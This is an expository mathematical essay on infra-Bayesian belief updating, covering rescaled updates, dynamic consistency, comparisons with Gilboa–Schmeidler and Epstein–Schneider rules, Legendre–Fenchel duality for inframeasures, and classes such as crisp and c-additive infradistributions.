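The update subtracts the same amount from all payoffs and divides them by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. After heads in the example, the constant 0 is worth 0.25 and the constant 1 is worth 0.75, so the agent subtracts 0.25 from every b and then divides everything by 0.5. Both measures then have a total of 1, all of it on heads, with b at 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. The agent began with an ordinary credal set and no longer has one, and Kosoy has said that this generally happens.

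If the belief has a single member μ, the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The terms that contain g cancel, leaving

E[f | L] = μ(L·f) / μ(L)

Let g be the payoff the agent would get if it had observed something else. For a single probability measure, the terms involving g cancel and the update reduces to Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian agent can ignore g. These terms don't cancel for a set of measures, because the worst case for a combined payoff need not be the worst case for either part.

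Rescaling fails when the denominator is 0. With a single distribution, this happens only if the observation had probability 0, but with a set it can happen even if most members assigned the observation a high probability. If the example included a third environment, in which the coin always lands tails and every reward is 0, that environment would have no measure left and a b of 0 after heads. The worst case would then be 0 whatever the agent says, so the agent would have no basis for a choice, even though the other two environments gave heads a probability of 1/2.

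A prior over several hypotheses limits the damage. Kosoy and Appel prove a counterpart of Bayes' theorem, in which hypothesis i has weight w_i and P_i is its own denominator in the rescaling formula. The new weights are

w_i′ = w_i·P_i / Σ_j w_j·P_j

A hypothesis whose update fails has P_i = 0 and drops out, as long as the update succeeds for some other hypothesis. P_i replaces the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation. For a set of measures, P_i is the difference between what the agent could guarantee itself if things went as well as possible inside the event and what it could guarantee if they went as badly as possible, so it measures how much is at stake inside the event.

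This makes the weights depend on g. Suppose two hypotheses each have a weight of 1/2: the earlier partial hypothesis, which leaves the odd-numbered bits open, and the full hypothesis, under which every bit is 1 with probability 0.6. Bit 1 then turns out to be 1. If g is 0 everywhere, P_i is the lowest probability of the observation in each set, which is 0 for the partial hypothesis and 0.6 for the full one. The weight of the partial hypothesis falls to 0, although it leaves bit 1 open. If g is 1 everywhere, P_i is the highest probability, which is 1 for the partial hypothesis and 0.6 for the full one, and the weight of the partial hypothesis rises to 1/1.6 = 0.625.

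### Whether the result is a belief

The updated object therefore depends on what the agent has seen, what it wants, and what it would have done after a different observation. Suppose the agent in Kosoy and Appel's example had mistakenly planned to say "heads" on tails. Then b is 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent should now say "heads". Only the plan for tails, which did not occur, differs from the original example.

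A belief, in the ordinary sense, should not change because of such a plan. Two agents that start with the same credal set and see the same thing may rank their options differently because their goals differ. It seems more accurate to call the whole updated set a state for making decisions, which contains a belief. The factual part is in the raw measures, which, before rescaling, give each member's predictions within the event and the probability it assigned to the event. These measures do not depend on g. The b terms determine which of them matters for the next choice.

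Some dependence on payoffs outside the observed event is hard to avoid. Suppose an update rule compares options by giving them all the same payoff outside the event. The economist Pires points out that the result will depend on which payoff is used whenever preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg's subjects violated this principle, and maximin agents do too. An agent can use one fixed payoff for every problem, but then its updated preferences may conflict with its earlier plan.

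The blog post *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* shows how g affects the update, using two bell-shaped priors over where someone left a phone in a dark room. The priors are updated after a red light blinks. With g = 0, both shift towards the light, and each shrinks according to how badly it predicted the light. With g = 1, the prior that predicted the light badly grows. The post interprets this as extreme caution, in which the searcher never discards the other hypothesis and may start again at the slightest sign of trouble.

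But the growth comes from the off-event term, and a large off-event term makes a member less likely to be the worst case. With g = 1 and rescaling, distribution A from earlier becomes a measure with total 1 and b = 0, and distribution B becomes one with total 0.02 and b = 0.98. Under B, every payoff between 0 and 1 has a value of at least 0.98, so the agent almost always follows A, whereas the poor predictor dominates when g = 0.

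The update is also hard to compute, because b depends on what the agent would have done, and how well that would have gone, on every branch it did not reach. As adamShimi notes, the update lets an agent work out its decisions as it goes, instead of committing to everything at the start, but does not solve the problem of computing the utility of the other branches. Kosoy and Appel treat full knowledge of one's policy on those branches as a theoretical gold standard that real agents don't meet.

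### Older rules for sets

Economists had several rules for updating sets of priors before 2020. One of them, full Bayesian updating, conditions every prior in the set on the observation. It requires no utility function or plan, so its result is a belief in the ordinary sense. But it gives up dynamic consistency and discards information about how likely each prior made the observation.

It also allows dilation, in which every possible observation widens the set. Let bit 1 be anything and let bit 2 come from a fair coin, as in the partial hypothesis. The agent can buy a bet for 0.4 that pays 1 if bit 2 is 1, so its expected gain is 0.1. Before it decides, someone tells it whether the two bits are equal. If bit 1 had probability p of being 1, bit 2 is 1 with probability p after the report "equal" and 1 − p after "unequal". Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens the probability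 that bit 2 is 1 from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

An agent that conditions every measure in its set now refuses the bet after either report. Because it can predict this, it would pay beforehand not to hear the report. A dynamically consistent agent still buys the bet after either report, because its update preserves how it ranked the plans at the start. Buying after either report guarantees a gain of 0.1, while buying only after "unequal" has a worst case of −0.2. People may behave more like the dynamically consistent agent. In 2019, Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva reported experimental evidence that ambiguity-averse people do not show dilation after ambiguous information.

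A second rule, maximum-likelihood updating, comes from *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993). It keeps only the priors that assign the observation the highest probability, then conditions them on the observation. This helps with the biased coin, because after one head only the bias of 0.8 remains and the agent guesses heads. It does not help with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, which assign heads the same probability, so the agent keeps both and is again indifferent. It also does not prevent dilation in the two-bit example, because the report "equal" has probability 1/2 for every value of p.

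The two rules also fail in opposite ways when an agent knows almost nothing. Suppose a coin's constant bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Full Bayesian updating leaves the whole interval in place however many flips the agent sees. Maximum-likelihood updating discards everything except a bias of exactly 1 after a single head, so the agent becomes certain that the coin will never land tails. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) proposes a general rule that includes both as special cases and avoids their problems with complete ignorance. The agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is more confident in and gives up only those it is less confident in. This requires degrees of confidence, which a plain credal set doesn't include.

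Gilboa and Schmeidler's work is closer to infra-Bayesianism than their maximum-likelihood rule alone suggests. As Pires describes it, they consider rules that compare two options by giving both the same outcome h wherever the observed event fails, so h plays the role of g. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting h to the best possible prize. The agent then acts as if everything would have been perfect had the event not occurred, which they thought suited a pessimist. For people whose preferences fit both a set of priors and a single non-additive probability (one for which the probabilities of an event and its opposite need not sum to 1), this choice gives the same result as maximum-likelihood updating. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, it corresponds to an off-event utility of 1, which is also used for updating on one's own action.

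Kosoy has since said that the correct update rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper, expressed through preferences. The practical difference is the choice of g. Setting g to a fixed best prize doesn't require knowing the agent's plan, but the agent then keeps to its plan only by chance. For the environments COPY and REVERSE HEADS, this choice sets b to 0.5 in both, and the agent is indifferent.

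In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restricted the sets instead of the update. They fixed the order in which information will arrive and required the set to be rectangular, meaning that any forecast the set allows for the next observation can be combined with any beliefs it allows after each possible result. Conditioning every member of a rectangular set is dynamically consistent.

The drawback is that many useful beliefs are not rectangular. The set containing COPY and REVERSE HEADS becomes rectangular only if we add environments that behave like one after heads and like the other after tails. One of these gives a reward of 0 for saying "tails" after heads and 0.5 for saying it after tails, so always saying "tails" now guarantees only 0.25, the same as naming the side that came up. The agent is consistent because it was already indifferent between these two policies at the start.

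The loss is even greater for the biased coin. Making its set rectangular allows the bias to change between flips, so the guarantee for guessing the second flip falls from 0.68 to 0.2. The coin was learnable because its bias was assumed to stay fixed, and the rectangular set drops that assumption. For an agent that is supposed to learn, this seems worse than having to keep track of b.

### Whether a later self should obey

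Everything so far assumes that it is desirable to agree with the earlier plan. The reader who changed the payoff in REVERSE HEADS to 0.1 questioned this. Once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" earns at least 0.1 and saying "tails" may earn nothing. He saw no reason to think that the past self, who insists on "tails", is right and the present self is wrong.

Kosoy replied that the same objection applies to Bayesian agents. Priors are subjective, so one can also ask why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. She considers it useful to ask what happens if the past self can enforce its opinions, and dynamic consistency describes that case. She added that performance guarantees for learning algorithms are stated from the point of view of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that prior.

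Appel asked whether the reader, told about a problem of this kind in advance, would give something up for a mechanism that bound the later self. In the reader's own version, a maximin agent would give up as much as 0.2, because it can guarantee only 0.3 if the later self will say "heads" after heads, compared with 0.5 under the original plan. Inconsistency is therefore a loss by the earlier self's standards. This doesn't show that the later self is making a mistake by its own standards, and someone who rejects the authority of plans can accept the whole calculation.

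Kosoy also allows for cases in which an earlier self should defer to a later one, for example because the later self has run computations whose results the earlier self could not foresee. The agent's beliefs about the outside world can then change in ways the usual update rule does not describe, but the rule applies again if the agent treats the results of those computations as observations too.

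Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, doubted that dynamic consistency matters much for agents with limited abilities. He had in mind what he calls model splintering, in which an agent encounters situations its model of the world did not cover and has to change the model, usually permanently. The strongest arguments for consistency show that an inconsistent agent will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. In Armstrong's view, these arguments rely on the agent returning to a situation much like the one it started in, which doesn't happen in model splintering. He asked for a weaker requirement, that the agent not lose too much utility through inconsistency.

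Kosoy saw no need for a weaker requirement when the theory already satisfies the stronger one, although she expected practical algorithms to use simpler updates. She suspected that in some environments where the agent can always return to any state, it could forget everything except its current state with a loss roughly proportional to 1 − γ, where γ is the agent's discount factor per time step. A patient agent would therefore lose almost nothing. Armstrong answered that he wanted to model how people cope with such changes, and people are not usually consistent. Appel said that relaxed versions would be extremely interesting if anyone found them.

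Economists have built at least one rule with a similar aim. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* describes people who have a benchmark prior and a set of other plausible priors. When they receive information, they move the benchmark within the set by maximum likelihood, in the way that makes their behaviour as dynamically consistent as possible, and then apply Bayes' rule. The rule is meant to describe how people reason, and it reproduces most of the commonly observed biases in probabilistic reasoning.

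Kosoy's reply is convincing where the agent could have described the new situation from the start. The proof of dynamic consistency compares policies over histories that the original belief already contains. If an agent meets something that its model could not represent, it has no earlier plan for that case, and the theorem does not apply. Armstrong's splintering models are cases of this kind. He also suggested that because consistency takes computation, an agent should maintain it only when others could exploit inconsistency. It does take computation, since the agent must evaluate every branch that did not occur.

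## One belief written as a set and as an expectation

An agent can hold an infra-Bayesian belief either as a set of pairs (m, b) or as a rule that gives each payoff its worst-case expectation. Neither form contains information that the other lacks, although many different sets produce the same expectations. The raw update gives the same result whether the agent applies it to the pairs or to the expectations.

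### Different sets with the same values

Suppose again that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. Write each a-measure as three numbers: its measure on rain, its measure on dry weather, and b. The ends of the interval are (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.6, 0.4, 0). A payoff of r if it rains and d if it stays dry then has the worst-case expectation

min( 0.3r + 0.7d, 0.6r + 0.4d )

If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent could add any of the following points to its set without changing this value:

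| Added point | How it arises | Why it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.55, 0) | Halfway between the two ends | An average is never below the lower of two values |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | The second end with more guaranteed value | It is worth 0.2 more than that end |
| (0.6, 0.5, 0) | The second end with more measure on dry weather | It is worth 0.1d more |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | The second end with 0.1 moved from rain to b | It is worth 0.1(1 − r) more |

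Kosoy and Appel therefore treat two sets as the same belief if they give every payoff the same worst-case expectation.

It is not enough to compare the probabilities of events. Halpern and Pucella (2014), in *Reasoning about Expectation*, give an example with three outcomes, which pay 1, 2 and 3, and four distributions:

| Distribution | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 | Expected payoff |
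|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 21/8 |
| B | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 14/8 |
| C | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 | 13/8 |
| D | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 11/8 |

In the set of A, B and C, the lowest probability is 0 for each single outcome and 3/8 for each pair of outcomes. Adding D doesn't change these probabilities, but it lowers the worst-case expectation from 13/8 to 11/8. An agent offered 12/8 for certain would therefore refuse it under the smaller set and accept it under the larger one.

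### The largest set

One of the sets that express a given belief contains all the others. Kosoy and Appel use this largest set as the belief's canonical form. They construct it from any of the other sets by adding three kinds of points.

Closure adds boundary points. If an agent believes that the chance of rain is strictly above 0.3, its set contains distributions with chances as close to 0.3 as we like, but none that minimizes the value of the rain bet. Adding the distribution with a chance of exactly 0.3 gives the bet a true minimum. Convexity adds all mixtures of points in the set, which never lower a minimum. For each point in the set, upper completion adds every point that gives all payoffs at least as high a value.

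The allowed payoffs determine what upper completion may add. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an addition may have negative measure in some places. In the rain example, the point (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is (0.6, 0.4, 0) plus (−0.1, 0, 0.1). Both points are a-measures, but the term added to get from one to the other is not. Kosoy and Appel's 2020 posts therefore introduce sa-measures, which are pairs (m, b) in which m may be negative in places, as long as the negative part totals no more than b. An sa-measure gives every payoff between 0 and 1 a value of at least 0, so adding one to a point never lowers the point's value.

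These three steps add every point that can be added. Take a set that is closed, convex and upper complete, and a point outside it. By a standard separation theorem, some linear function m(g) + c·b, where g is a continuous function and c a number, is lower at that point than anywhere in the set. This function cannot be negative on any sa-measure, because otherwise adding larger and larger multiples of that sa-measure would lower it without limit inside the set. Three kinds of sa-measure then determine what it looks like:

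- The pair with no measure and b = 1 shows that c ≥ 0.
- A unit of measure at outcome x, with b = 0, shows that g(x) ≥ 0.
- A unit of negative measure at x, with b = 1, shows that g(x) ≤ c.

So g is c times some payoff f between 0 and 1, and c is above 0 because g is not 0 everywhere. The outside point gives f a lower value than any point in the set, so adding it to the set would change the belief. Kosoy and Appel do not present this part of the theory as new, and expect that someone in convex analysis has already proved a more general version.

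A belief also has a smaller standard form, the set of its minimal points. A point is minimal if it does not equal another point of the set plus a harmless addition. For the rain belief, the minimal points are the ordinary distributions with a chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.6. Every other point of a closed set is a minimal point plus a harmless addition, so the agent can ignore it when looking for the worst case. Two closed, convex sets express the same belief exactly when they have the same minimal points.

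Kosoy and Appel later dropped sa-measures by allowing more payoffs. If payoffs can be negative, the point (0.6, 0.5, 0) is no longer harmless, because its extra measure on dry weather lowers the value of any payoff with d below 0. The wider the range of payoffs, the less upper completion can add:

| Payoffs allowed | Harmless additions |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Any sa-measure |
| 0 or more | Any a-measure |
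| Any bounded payoff | Only a larger b |

Under the last convention, the largest set for the rain belief contains every distribution that gives rain a probability from 0.3 to 0.6, each paired with every b of at least 0. Nothing in the set is negative, and finding a minimal point only requires lowering b as far as the set allows. Appel recalls that the two of them changed their minds about three times over which additions to allow.

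### The duality theorem

An inframeasure is a belief in this largest form. The central theorem about inframeasures, which Kosoy and Appel call Legendre–Fenchel duality after a standard transformation in convex analysis, identifies exactly which rules for valuing payoffs come from one. Let ψ be a functional, meaning a rule that gives each bounded, continuous payoff f a number ψ(f). If the outcomes form a compact space, inframeasures correspond one to one with the functionals that satisfy four conditions:

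| Condition on ψ | What it requires | What it means for the set |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | If f is at least f′ everywhere, ψ(f) ≥ ψ(f′) | No measure is negative anywhere |
| Concave | ψ(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ pψ(f) + (1 − p)ψ(f′) for p from 0 to 1 | Each value is a minimum over the set |
| Lipschitz | For some fixed λ, changing f by at most ε changes ψ(f) by at most λε | No measure has a total above λ |
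| At least 0 at 0 | ψ(0) ≥ 0 | No b is negative |

An infradistribution is an inframeasure with ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1. The rescaling step after an update restores these two conditions. In the set, they mean that the lowest b is 0 and the lowest sum of b and the measure's total is 1. An ordinary probability distribution satisfies all the conditions for an infradistribution, but it must also be linear, whereas an infradistribution need only be concave. Because this is the only difference, much of probability theory has an infra-Bayesian counterpart.

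The theorem is easiest to picture with a single outcome. A payoff is then just a number x, and a pair with total measure λ is the straight line λx + b. A set of pairs is a set of lines, and the worst-case expectation is the lowest line at each x. Going the other way, a concave curve is the lower edge of its own tangents. Take ψ(x) = 2x − x² for x from 0 to 1. Its tangent at t is the line

(2 − 2t)·x + t²

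which lies above the curve by (x − t)² and touches it only at x = t. The tangents therefore give back the whole curve. As a set, this belief has a minimal point for every t from 0 to 1, with total measure 2 − 2t and b = t². The curve √x, by contrast, violates the Lipschitz condition, because its tangents become arbitrarily steep near 0 and the measures would have no upper limit.

Going from a set to a functional is the easy direction. The functional's value at f is the minimum of m(f) + b over the pairs (m, b) in the set. Each m(f) + b is linear in f plus a constant, so their minimum is concave. The minimum is also monotone because no measure is negative, and it is Lipschitz if the measures' total masses are bounded.

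To go from a functional to a set, collect every pair that never gives a payoff less than ψ does. For a given measure m, the smallest b that achieves this is

b(m) = the supremum over f of [ ψ(f) − m(f) ]

Every pair in this collection gives f a value of at least ψ(f), so it remains to show that some pair gives it exactly ψ(f). Since ψ is concave and continuous, it has a tangent at f that is never below it. The tangent has the form m(·) + b, where m could be a signed measure. If m gave a negative value to some payoff h ≥ 0, the tangent would fall from f to f + h, while ψ would not, because it is monotone. The tangent would then be below ψ at f + h, which is impossible, so m is nowhere negative. At the payoff 0 the tangent equals b, so b ≥ ψ(0) ≥ 0. The tangent is therefore an a-measure in the collection. A separation argument like the earlier one shows that the collection is the largest set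 for ψ.

The formula for b(m) also shows how close a distribution is to being part of a belief. For example, a 0.2 chance of rain lies outside the interval from 0.3 to 0.6. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the gap ψ(f) − m(f) is largest for the rain bet, where it is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The largest set therefore includes this distribution when it is paired with a b of at least 0.1. If any bounded payoff is allowed, raising the stake on the rain bet can make the gap arbitrarily large, so no b is large enough and the set excludes the distribution.

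Non-compact spaces of outcomes, such as the whole numbers, require a further condition. For every ε above 0, there must be a compact set of outcomes such that two payoffs that agree on it differ in expectation by at most ε times their largest difference elsewhere. The compact sets of whole numbers are the finite ones. An agent that has no idea which whole number will come up violates the condition, because all the probability might lie outside any given finite set. Infinite histories with finitely many possible actions and observations form a compact space, so the condition rarely matters for the agents in this theory.

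### Operations in both forms

Any operation on beliefs can be written in either form. In the table below, Ψ is the set that corresponds to ψ, and g is a continuous function from one space of outcomes to another.

| Operation | On sets | On expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Ψ₁ is contained in Ψ₂ | ψ₁(f) ≥ ψ₂(f) for every f |
| Union | Pool the sets, then take the largest form | min( ψ₁(f), ψ₂(f) ) |
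| Intersection | Keep the pairs in both largest sets | Supremum of pψ₁(f₁) + (1 − p)ψ₂(f₂) over all p, f₁, f₂ with pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂ ≤ f |
| Pushforward along g | Move each measure along g and keep its b, then take the largest form | ψ(f∘g), where f∘g is the payoff f(g(x)) |
| Pullback along g | Keep every pair whose pushforward is in Ψ | Supremum of ψ(f′) over all f′ with f′∘g ≤ f |

The ordering compares how much two beliefs rule out. A smaller set guarantees at least as much for every payoff as a larger set that contains it. Kosoy prefers to put larger sets higher, which makes union the join (the least upper bound) and intersection the meet (the greatest lower bound), while Appel first put more informative beliefs higher. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) uses Kosoy's direction for closed, convex credal sets and notes that they form a complete lattice, in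 which any collection of sets, even an infinite one, has a join and a meet. The empty set must be included for the lattice to be complete.

An agent combines two beliefs that it takes to be true together by intersecting their sets. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6, and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.8. If both are right, the chance is between 0.5, the second forecaster's lower bound, and 0.6, the first forecaster's upper bound. The rain bet is worth 0.3 under the first forecast, 0.5 under the second, and 0.5 under both together. The dry bet is worth 0.4 under the first, 0.2 under the second, and 0.4 under both together.

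Intersection only works with the largest set that represents each belief. The two-member sets {0.3, 0.6} and {0.5, 0.8} express the same beliefs as the two intervals but have no member in common, so intersecting them would wrongly suggest that the forecasters contradict each other. Union works with any sets that represent the two beliefs, because pooling them always gives the right minimum.

In this example, each bet's combined value is the higher of its two separate values. With more outcomes, two beliefs can guarantee more together than either does alone. Suppose the weather may be rain, snow or dry, and the agent learns that rain has a chance of at least 0.4 and snow a chance of at least 0.3. A bet that pays 1 if it rains or snows is worth 0.4 under the first belief and 0.3 under the second, but 0.7 under both together. The formula in the table gives this value by splitting the bet into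 f₁, which pays 2 if it rains, and f₂, which pays 2 if it snows, so that their average is the original bet. f₁ is worth 0.8 under the first belief and f₂ is worth 0.6 under the second, and the average of these values is 0.7.

The split uses payoffs of 2. If payoffs may not exceed 1, the bet is worth only 0.4 under the intersection of the two largest sets, because both sets contain the a-measure with 0.1 on rain, 0.6 on dry weather and b = 0.3. In the first set, it comes from taking a distribution with 0.4 on rain and moving 0.3 of that into b. In the second, it comes from taking a distribution with 0.1 on rain and 0.3 on snow and moving the 0.3 on snow into b. Because the sets share this a-measure, the information about snow no longer helps with this bet. Appel spent a month trying to make intersection and related operations behave well for payoffs between 0 and 1, then gave up and switched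 to bounded payoffs.

If the forecasts were 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8, no distribution would satisfy both. The expectations would also conflict, because the second forecast guarantees 0.6 for the rain bet and the first guarantees 0.6 for the dry bet, but the two bets together pay exactly 1. An intersection is a proper infradistribution exactly when it still gives the constants 0 and 1 their own values. For infinitely many beliefs, it is enough that the intersection of every finite selection passes this test.

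Pushforward and pullback move a belief between more and less detailed descriptions. Suppose the possible outcomes are rain, snow and dry, and a map g sends rain and snow to "wet" and dry to "dry". The pushforward of a belief about the three outcomes is the belief it implies about wet and dry. The pullback turns a belief about wet and dry into one about the three outcomes, assuming as little as possible. If the chance of wet weather is between 0.3 and 0.6, the pullback contains every distribution over rain, snow and dry in which rain and snow together have a chance in that range. Over this set, a bet that pays 1 on rain or snow has a lowest expected value of 0.3, but a bet that pays 1 on rain alone has a lowest expected value of 0, because all the wet weather might be snow.

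Pulling a belief back and then pushing it forward returns the original belief, as long as g reaches every outcome that the belief allows. Pushing forward first loses information. For example, a distribution with 0.2 on rain, 0.2 on snow and 0.6 on dry pushes forward to 0.4 on wet and 0.6 on dry, and pulling this back allows any split of the 0.4 between rain and snow.

Pullback and intersection together combine beliefs about separate things without assuming independence. Suppose the chance of rain is exactly 0.5 both today and tomorrow. Pulling each belief back to the weather on both days and intersecting the results gives the set of all joint distributions with these two chances. Within this set, the probability of rain on both days ranges from 0 to 0.5, while a Bayesian who assumed independence would assign it 0.25. A different operation, the semidirect product, builds a belief about a sequence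 one step at a time.

### Choosing between the forms

Proofs are usually shorter with functionals. For example, it makes no difference whether an agent mixes several beliefs by weight before or after pushing them forward. Write ψ_i for the beliefs and w_i for their weights. Either way, the value of a payoff f is

Σ_i w_i·ψ_i(f∘g)

because pushing forward only replaces f with f∘g, and mixing only takes a weighted sum. A direct proof with sets would have to show that two collections of a-measures, built in different ways, have exactly the same members. Appel later blamed some of the long proofs and definitions in an early post on having worked only with sets.

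Sets are usually more intuitive than expectations. Intersecting two intervals shows what two forecasts imply together more easily than maximising over every way to split a payoff. We can also follow a few members of a set through an update and see which becomes the worst case, as with COPY and REVERSE HEADS.

Sets are also easier to store on a computer if they have finitely many corners. Aryal and colleagues keep only the extreme minimal points, the minimal points that are not mixtures of others. For the rain belief, these are the two ends of the interval. The raw update is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and cannot create new corners. The agent can therefore update only the corners, and some may become redundant.

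Mixing hypotheses takes more computation, because each combination of corners may produce a new corner. A mixture of ten hypotheses with two corners each can have as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. Some beliefs have infinitely many corners, such as the one represented by the curve 2x − x², which has a different tangent at every point.

When the set has finitely many corners, the functional is piecewise linear. Each corner is the worst case for a range of payoffs, and the expectation is linear within that range. For the rain belief, a 0.3 chance of rain is the worst case for every payoff that is higher in rain, and a 0.6 chance is the worst case for every payoff that is higher in dry weather. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) studies these ranges for imprecise models of processes that change over time. A direct method would have to find the worst case again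 at every moment, but while the solution stays in one range, the process is linear and the same corner remains the worst case.

### Lower previsions, risk measures and domains

Part of the duality theorem is much older than infra-Bayesianism. As Halpern and Pucella explain, coherent lower previsions, Walley's buying prices for gambles, correspond one to one with closed, convex sets of probability distributions. The largest set for a lower prevision contains every distribution under which each gamble is worth at least its price. The conditions on the prices are stricter than those for inframeasures:

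- A higher payoff never has a lower price.
- Two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate prices.
- Multiplying a gamble by a positive number multiplies its price by that number, and adding a constant to the gamble adds the same constant to its price.

The last condition fails when b varies between pairs. For example, with ψ(x) = 2x − x², doubling a payoff from 0.25 to 0.5 raises its value only from 0.4375 to 0.75. Credal sets have no b terms, so they form a special class of infradistributions that Kosoy and Appel call crisp.

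Appel wrote that earlier work on imprecise probability did not seem to have gone beyond this class. Mathematical finance has a closer relative, however. A convex risk measure gives the amount of capital that would make a risky position acceptable. With its sign reversed, it becomes a concave value for the position's payoff f, and under standard technical conditions this value has the form

min over Q of ( E_Q[f] + α(Q) )

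where Q ranges over probability distributions and α(Q) is a penalty. The penalty enters the formula exactly as b does, but people interpret it differently. In finance, a large α(Q) usually means that the analyst does not take Q very seriously. In infra-Bayesianism, a large b means that the agent has already secured value in cases that did not happen. In both, a large extra term makes a distribution less likely to be the worst case. Inframeasures are still more general, because their measures need not total 1.

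A more recent treatment comes from domain theory, the branch of computer science that studies partial information and how computation refines it. In *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) order compact credal sets by reverse inclusion, so that smaller sets are higher and single distributions are at the top. They show that convex polytopes, which have finitely many corners, can approximate any compact convex credal set. They also map each credal set to the interval of probabilities it allows for an event, and prove that as the polytopes approach a credal set, their intervals approach its interval.

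This suggests that an agent can handle a credal set with infinitely many corners by replacing the set with a polytope that contains it. The polytope's worst-case expectations are no higher than the original set's, so the agent may underestimate what it can guarantee but will not overestimate it.

The map contains less information than an expectation functional, because it gives only a probability interval for each event. Halpern and Pucella's two sets, one of three distributions and one of four, have the same interval for every event but give different expectations for some payoffs. Edalat and colleagues also update by conditioning every distribution in the set, so an agent using their rule could still abandon its earlier plans.

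## The kinds of sets in use and what each can express

An agent that starts with a credal set usually has a more general set after one update. Kosoy and Appel distinguish several classes between credal sets and general infradistributions. These differ in the values they allow for λ, the total of each measure, and b, the guaranteed value.

### From single distributions to general infradistributions

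Each belief in the table below contains the a-measure (0.3, 0.7, 0), which represents an ordinary 0.3 chance of rain. Every belief except the single distribution also contains an a-measure based on a 0.6 chance of rain, with a different total, a different b, or both. The conditions apply to minimal points. Payoffs can be any bounded real numbers. In the formulas, a is any nonnegative number and c is any constant.

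| Class | Condition on the set | Property of the expectation | Added a-measure | Value of the dry bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single distribution | One minimal point, with λ = 1 and b = 0 | ψ(f + f′) = ψ(f) + ψ(f′) | None | 0.7 |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | ψ(c + af) = c + aψ(f) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 |
| Homogenous | b = 0 | ψ(af) = aψ(f) | (0.9, 0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| Cohomogenous | λ + b = 1 | ψ(1 + af) = 1 − a + aψ(1 + f) | (0.48, 0.32, 0.2) | 0.52 |
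| C-additive | λ = 1 | ψ(c + f) = c + ψ(f) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| General | Lowest b is 0, lowest λ + b is 1 | ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1 | (0.54, 0.36, 0.2) | 0.56 |

The rain bet is worth 0.3 in every row. The dry bet is worth least under the crisp belief, where the 0.6 chance of rain counts in full. In the rows below, the same distribution lowers the dry bet's value less because of the extra measure or guaranteed value.

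Any single probability distribution is a crisp belief, and every crisp belief is homogenous, cohomogenous and c-additive. These three classes have the conditions b = 0, λ + b = 1 and λ = 1, respectively. Any two of the conditions imply the third, so any two of the classes overlap only in the crisp beliefs. General infradistributions include all of these classes.

Crisp beliefs also include a class that Kosoy and Appel call sharp. A sharp belief contains every distribution over some set of possible outcomes, so a payoff's value under that belief is its minimum over those outcomes. If the only outcomes are rain and dry weather, the only sharp beliefs are certain rain, certain dry weather, and total uncertainty.

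Appel explains the non-crisp classes by the objections someone might have. Homogenous beliefs suit someone who accepts measures of any size but objects to guaranteed value. C-additive beliefs suit someone who accepts guaranteed value but wants every measure to be a probability distribution. Under a cohomogenous belief, we can read λ as the probability that the experiment takes place, with the agent receiving a payoff of 1 if it doesn't. We can't read homogenous beliefs this way because their measures can total more than 1.

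Crisp beliefs are the most convenient for an agent that collects rewards over time. If it has already received r and discounts the future by γ, then ψ(r + γf) = r + γψ(f), so it can plan for the future reward f without keeping track of r. Crisp beliefs can also express quite partial knowledge. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), each hypothesis in one class restricts the outcome of only one recommended action in each state. For that action, the credal set contains every distribution under which the reward plus some function of the next state has an expected value of at least a fixed number, while for any other action it contains every distribution.

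Some credal sets come from other fields. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that a smoothed adversary, a standard opponent in online learning, is a special case. This opponent can choose any distribution under which each event is at most a fixed number of times as likely as under a reference distribution. If the reference is a fair coin and the fixed number is 1.2, the probability of heads can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

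### Bets of intermediate size

Non-crisp beliefs can recommend choices that no credal set would. Suppose an agent has $2 and can bet x dollars at even odds on outcome 1. It ends up with 2 + x if outcome 1 occurs and 2 − x if outcome 0 occurs. One a-measure in its belief has half a unit of measure on outcome 1, none on outcome 0, and b = 0.5. The other is an ordinary distribution that gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.4. Their values are

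0.5(2 + x) + 0.5 = 1.5 + 0.5x

0.4(2 + x) + 0.6(2 − x) = 2 − 0.2x

The worst case is 1.5 if the agent bets nothing and 1.6 if it bets everything. The best bet is x = 5/7, where both values are about 1.86.

Under a crisp belief, the best choice in such a bet is to stake everything or nothing, because not betting has the same value, here 2, under every member of a credal set. With b terms, that value can differ between members, so the worst-case member can change as the stake grows.

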